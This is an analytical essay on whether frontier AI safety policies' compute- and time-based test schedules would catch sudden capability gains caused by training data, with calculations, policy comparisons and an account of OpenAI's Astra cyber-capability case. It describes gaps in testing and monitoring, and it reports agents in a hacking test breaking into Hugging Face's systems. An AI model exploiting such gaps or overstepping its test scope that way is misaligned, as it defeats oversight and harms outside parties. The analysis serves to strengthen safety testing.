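A dangerous ability is knowledge-bound if the main obstacle is a lack of specific facts, and skill-bound if it mostly requires general skills that a model can learn from many parts of the corpus. Many real tasks require both facts and skills. The filtering experiments mainly measured knowledge, but a model that can answer questions about hazardous biology may still be unable to plan a project or work out why an experiment failed.

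In another test, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well, so they had kept the skill of finding and using information and lacked only the facts. The questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert who had the passage, so the test provides little evidence about harder reasoning.

A model can still get knowledge that was filtered out of its corpus through a search tool or a document supplied by a user. Restoring the same text to the corpus should therefore make less difference for a model with good search tools, at least for facts that are easy to find. It would matter more for knowledge that is scattered across many sources or that a user would not know to look for.

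Hacking is harder to prevent by filtering. To find a security flaw, a model has to read code, work out how a program behaves and test what happens with unusual input. Ordinary programming and debugging teach all of these skills. A developer could remove descriptions of known attacks, but removing everything that helps with hacking would also make the model worse at programming and at defending computer systems. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones and whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless data. No published experiment seems to have removed text about cybersecurity and measured the effect on hacking.

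Adding a small collection of hacking texts is therefore less likely to cause a large jump in a model that already programs well. A skill-bound ability could still improve suddenly if the model gained a missing component skill, or if reinforcement learning taught it to combine skills it already had. Such a gain would often raise scores on ordinary programming tests too.

A jump in a knowledge-bound ability could be much harder to notice. When O'Brien and colleagues removed the text about hazardous biology, the average score on general tests changed by less than two points. Putting the text back would probably change that score just as little, so only a test of the specific subject would reveal the difference.

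## Would safety tests timed by compute catch a data-driven jump?

Safety tests timed by compute would probably miss a data-driven jump in a single ability. A small block of data can greatly improve one ability while barely changing total compute or average loss, which are usually used to schedule these tests. Limits on the time between tests, along with tests before release, would catch many of these jumps, but often only after the developer had begun using the model internally. By 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were relying more on the calendar and staff judgement than on fixed multiples of compute to decide when to test.

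### What effective compute measures

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the compute, using it with the original amount doubles the effective compute.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defined effective compute as roughly the compute a developer would have needed to train a model without any improvements in technique. It suggested tracking this through a measure such as loss on a test set. The estimate works as follows:

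1. Train several models with the same method and plot how their test loss falls as compute grows.
2. Measure the new model's loss on the same test.
3. Find the point on the curve with that loss. The compute at that point is the new model's effective compute.

Suppose the old method reached a loss of 2.00 with one unit of compute and 1.95 with four. A new model with a loss of 1.95 has an effective compute of four units, no matter how little compute was used to train it.

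This assumes that a model's abilities all improve together as loss falls. That is a reasonable approximation while the data stay the same, as the comparison by Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggests. But after a change of data, a model might improve at programming as much as if its compute had grown fourfold and not improve at law at all, so no single figure could describe the change.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) partly addressed this problem. It defined effective compute by performance on relevant tasks, and Anthropic planned to track it on a weighted set of data related to dangerous abilities, including code and science. The company called this an open research question and said it might replace the measure.

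### The early test schedules

The early policies, except OpenAI's, combined a compute trigger with a time limit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised tests as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set the widest compute interval, a sixfold increase according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum.

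The table also shows how long each compute interval would last if effective compute grew ninefold a year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses that rate as an example, combining a threefold increase in compute with a threefold improvement in algorithms.

| Policy | Compute trigger | Time to reach it at ninefold growth a year | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2 times | About 4 months | No fixed limit |
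| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | About 8 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4 times | About 8 months | 6 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | About 10 months | 3 months |

At that rate, the time limits at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would expire before the compute triggers applied. The compute triggers would matter more during a large training run, when effective compute can grow severalfold within weeks.

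The time limits were meant to cover improvements that effective compute did not measure well. Google DeepMind's limit applied to progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic counted six months of progress in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. It said it used calendar time because it had no better measure.

### The safety buffer

Developers set a safety test's warning level below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, because a warning then would come too late. The gap between the two levels is the safety buffer, and it has to be large enough to cover the capability a model gains between tests.

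In 2023, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the warning level and the dangerous level, with tests after every fourfold increase. If a model fell just short of the warning level in one test, it would trigger the warning at the next, after its effective compute had grown fourfold. It would still need about 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level, which leaves some room for training to continue during the tests.

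Google DeepMind's buffer was at least sixfold, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. With a sixfold interval between tests, a buffer of exactly sixfold would allow a model just below the warning level at one test to reach the dangerous level by the next.

These calculations work only if the dangerous ability grows in step with effective compute, and new data can make it grow faster. When Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text, their largest model performed on medicine as if it had been trained with 30 to 7,000 times less compute, depending on the method. Restoring the text could therefore improve the model's medical ability far more than a sixfold increase in compute would. The models were small, and the experiment compared all of a subject's text with almost none, so most real changes to training data should have smaller effects.

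Anthropic's 2023 policy also counted a dangerous ability as present if further post-training, at less than 1% of the total training cost, would bring it out. The late phase that raised the Llama model's mathematics average by 34 points added only 0.2% to its compute. In principle, testers could find a data-driven jump before it happened by fine-tuning the model on similar data. But they would have to guess which data the developer was going to add and have some of it ready.

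The same policy also built a margin into how it scored its autonomy tests. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because developers could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. Passing half the tasks triggered the warning.

| Success rate on each try | Chance of passing with 10 tries | Chance of passing with 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
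| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% |

A model that succeeds 1% of the time on each task would usually not trigger the warning with ten tries per task. Yet Qu's experiment with Gemma showed that reinforcement learning can work even when successes are rarer than that. A buffer against that kind of gain needs many more tries per task.

### A gain too small to trigger a test

A narrow gain has little effect on effective compute. Suppose a developer adds late training data on a specialised subject that makes up 0.1% of the text used to measure loss, and the loss on that subject's text falls by 1 nat (the unit of loss when −log p uses natural logarithms). This is a large improvement, since the model now gives the correct tokens about 2.7 times as much probability on average.

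Suppose also that the reducible loss, the part that further training could remove, is 0.3 on average across all the text. With the old method, it shrinks in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is compute. The increase in effective compute follows in three steps:

1. The average loss falls by 0.1% of 1 nat, or 0.001.
2. The reducible loss therefore falls from 0.3 to 0.299.
3. To get the same improvement from compute alone, the developer would have to multiply it by (0.3/0.299)^(1/0.05), which is about 1.07.

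The new data therefore count as only 7% more effective compute. The next table shows how large the change would have to be to reach each early trigger.

| Trigger | Fall in average loss needed | Share of the text that would have to improve by 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.010 | 1.0% |
| 4 times | 0.020 | 2.0% |
| 6 times | 0.026 | 2.6% |

The same improvement would have to apply to about ten times as much text to reach even the strictest trigger. Other plausible constants lead to the same conclusion. Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law implies an exponent of about 0.18 when model size and data grow in balance, and a reducible loss of about 0.157 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With those values, the new data count as about 4% more effective compute.

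The choice of test text matters more than the constants. If the specialised subject made up 2% of a weighted set of text, the same gain would count as a fourfold increase and trigger a test under Anthropic's rule. The weighting Anthropic planned in 2025 could therefore make a big difference. But a broad collection of scientific text might still contain very little about the subject, and a developer can't give extra weight to a danger it hasn't thought of.

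### What time limits and pre-release tests leave open

Nobody has proposed timing safety tests by compute alone. A three-month or six-month limit on the time between tests applies however small the gain in average loss, and developers also test models before releasing them. These tests would catch many data-driven jumps if they covered the ability in question.

However, even with a time limit, a new ability could go unexamined for most of the interval between tests. Olmo 3's mid-training took about a day and a half, so a similar phase could start and finish soon after a round of tests. Anthropic also allowed about a month to complete a full assessment once a model had reached one of the triggers.

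Pre-release testing was not always thorough either. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a new model first underwent a preliminary assessment. If it was below the fourfold trigger and less than six months of other improvements had accumulated, it needed no further testing unless the official in charge of the policy ordered a full assessment. The preliminary assessment used automated tests in risky subjects, so it was better suited than average loss to catching a narrow gain, but it still depended on someone having chosen the right tests.

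The larger gap is internal use. Developers use new models for programming and research before the public can, and an intruder could steal the weights at any point. In summer 2026, OpenAI agents running a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident shows that a model can do harm before release, even while the developer is testing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the changes the company made afterward.

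Tests before internal use can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures. The failures involved behaviour rather than sudden gains in ability, but a test suite can miss both in the same way.

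### How the rules stood in 2026

The number of companies that had published such policies had grown to twelve by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three developers whose early schedules appear above now give compute multiples much less prominence.

Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic now commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include tests of the abilities of the models it covers and an overall assessment of risk. The policy's timing rules contain no compute trigger.

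Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of publicly releasing a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. The same requirement applies if it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (acting against its developer's intentions) or from automating research.

These rules could catch a data-driven jump even if compute had hardly changed. But someone first has to judge the model significantly more capable, and a narrow gain might not seem significant. The rule for internal models also leaves out chemical and biological weapons, although hazardous biology is the clearest case of dangerous knowledge that depends on a small part of the corpus. Relatively few people can use an internal model, so the main danger from such knowledge would come from theft or a malicious insider.

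Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), Google carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, with exceptions for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it examines various checkpoints after each post-training run for a material change in ability, and can then decide whether a new full assessment is necessary.

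The timing suits data-driven jumps because some effects of pretraining data appear only after reinforcement learning. The measurements are less suited to detecting these jumps. Google's check uses the model's origin, size, input and output types, and scores on general benchmarks. General scores barely changed when O'Brien and colleagues removed text about hazardous biology, so adding it back might not noticeably change them either. Google's framework allows but does not require short versions of its tests for dangerous abilities, which would be much more likely to detect such a change.

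Google has kept the idea of a safety buffer. It sets alert thresholds to warn when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or change the thresholds. This should help with a faster trend, but a one-off jump comes without an earlier speed-up to prompt those changes.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers agents used only internally if they substantially advance the frontier, and minor updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk during development, it will choose an earlier checkpoint to test.

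The rule about minor updates nearly describes a data-driven jump, but it works only if somebody notices the gain. OpenAI says models can now gain new abilities with less training than before, so it uses automated tests that it can run often, supported by slower investigations such as expert attacks on a model or laboratory studies.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it follows the Code, provides for automated tests before release and allows assessments during development. It mainly covers models released to the public, and applies to internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from a model evading oversight. OpenAI notes that, unlike its Preparedness Framework, this one depends on legal compute thresholds. Compute therefore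 still helps determine which models the rules cover, even where it doesn't determine when to test them.

According to the same document, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. This caution is especially useful for sudden gains, since a developer may have to act on the first few test results.

### The Astra case

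OpenAI had to make this kind of judgement in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that internal tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in programming and hacking by Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. For hacking, this roughly means a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

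OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. A significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems. The company had also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, and not to the Astra results.

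Further tests supported the initial judgement, and on 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found and used two flaws nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

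OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run on 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement.

The judgement-based rule worked as intended. OpenAI tightened its controls more than three weeks before it confirmed the result, and before the public had access. It did not cite a compute multiple in its account of the decision. This is encouraging for catching data-driven jumps, because the rule would apply whatever caused the improvement.

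The case is weaker evidence that such rules work quickly. OpenAI has not said when Astra gained these abilities, or how long the model had gone without a test, so outsiders can't calculate the delay. The company was already testing closely for hacking ability, using several test suites and outside experts. A sudden gain in a subject with few tests would be harder to spot. The framework was also not fully ready. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but the company was still planning a revision on 18 August.

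Astra may not have made a sudden jump. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 30.3% for its predecessor, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A steady improvement of that size can take a model past a threshold in a safety framework, which is a level that calls for stronger precautions, not a point where ability rises abruptly.

There is also no evidence that new data caused the improvement. Android Central reports that OpenAI credits Astra to better pretraining and reinforcement learning, among other things, but this doesn't separate data from compute or methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only diverse datasets in its account of training, and its overview mentions changes to the composition of the pretraining data as one reason for better alignment. OpenAI's three announcements don't attribute the hacking gains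 to data either. Programming and hacking improved together, which fits the view that hacking depends mostly on general programming skill.

### Triggers that would respond to data

None of the timing rules described here explicitly requires a new test when the training data change. A developer could add such a rule by counting how many tokens on each sensitive subject a model has been trained on, and retesting the model whenever one of those counts has doubled since the last test.

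Suppose a model has trained on 20 trillion tokens, including 10 billion about a hazardous area of biology. A late phase adds 100 billion tokens, 10% of them about the same area. This doubles the model's exposure to the subject, which triggers a test, although its total training tokens have risen by only 0.5%.

This rule would be most sensitive where a model had seen very little text on the subject. If thorough filtering had left only 10 million tokens, another 10 million would trigger a test. This is useful because the filtering experiments suggest that the first small amounts of text can have the largest effect.

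The count would have to include passages within documents on other subjects, since Rathi and Radford found much of the medical text there. It should also include synthetic data and the problems used in reinforcement learning. Some changes can affect what a model learns from the same text without altering the count, such as the loss of a competing source, a different order of training or a new learning-rate schedule.

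Developers could cover those cases by also testing at fixed points in training, whatever had happened to the data:

| Checkpoint to test | What the test could reveal |
|---|---|
| End of pretraining | A baseline for later comparisons |
| End of mid-training | Immediate gains from the late data |
| After a short, standard run of reinforcement learning on each of these two checkpoints | Gains that the late data made possible but did not produce directly |
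| End of full reinforcement learning | The combined effect on the finished model |

The short reinforcement learning runs matter because two checkpoints can start with the same score and then improve by very different amounts. These runs would work best with many attempts per question, so that testers could see rare successes. Small models trained on the new data could give some warning before the full run, though they might be below the relevant threshold.

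In 2023, Anthropic pointed out that checkpoints from the middle of training can seem less capable than they are because they have not yet had the fine-tuning that makes a model usable. It committed to fine-tuning these checkpoints before testing them, and recognised that serious tests could take a lot of time.

### The cost of testing more often

Compute would be a small part of the cost. Producing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one. If testers collected 100 answers of 5,000 tokens each to 1,000 different questions, they would generate 500 million tokens. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, this would take less than 0.001% of the training compute. Ten attempts at each of 1,000 long tasks, using a million tokens per attempt, would take about 0.02%. The short reinforcement learning runs would add more, depending on their length.

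Staff time and delay would be a much larger burden. If every data change triggered a month-long assessment, a mid-training phase of a day or two would hold up development for weeks. Developers also adjust their data mixtures often, and most adjustments are harmless.

Frequent testing would also produce false alarms. Suppose a developer runs 20 quick tests on each of ten checkpoints, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the developer should expect two false alarms per model and has an 87% chance of at least one. Repeating any test that raises an alarm before acting on the result would remove most of these.

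Testing in stages would keep the cost down. Anthropic's 2023 policy already allowed for simple tests first, with harder ones only if the simple results were concerning. A developer could run automated tests on sensitive subjects whenever the training data changed significantly, and call in experts only when a score rose unexpectedly. This would work less well for abilities that are hard to test automatically, such as planning a laboratory project.

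Training might not have to stop while the tests ran. According to the system card, OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before internal use, then go through a period of restricted access. A developer could similarly keep a checkpoint trained on new data away from the internet and most staff until the results came in.

Continuous monitoring could cover some of the remaining gaps, but it takes a lot of compute. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much as the activity being monitored. Because monitoring checks only what a model does, it could also miss a dangerous ability that nobody had tried to use.
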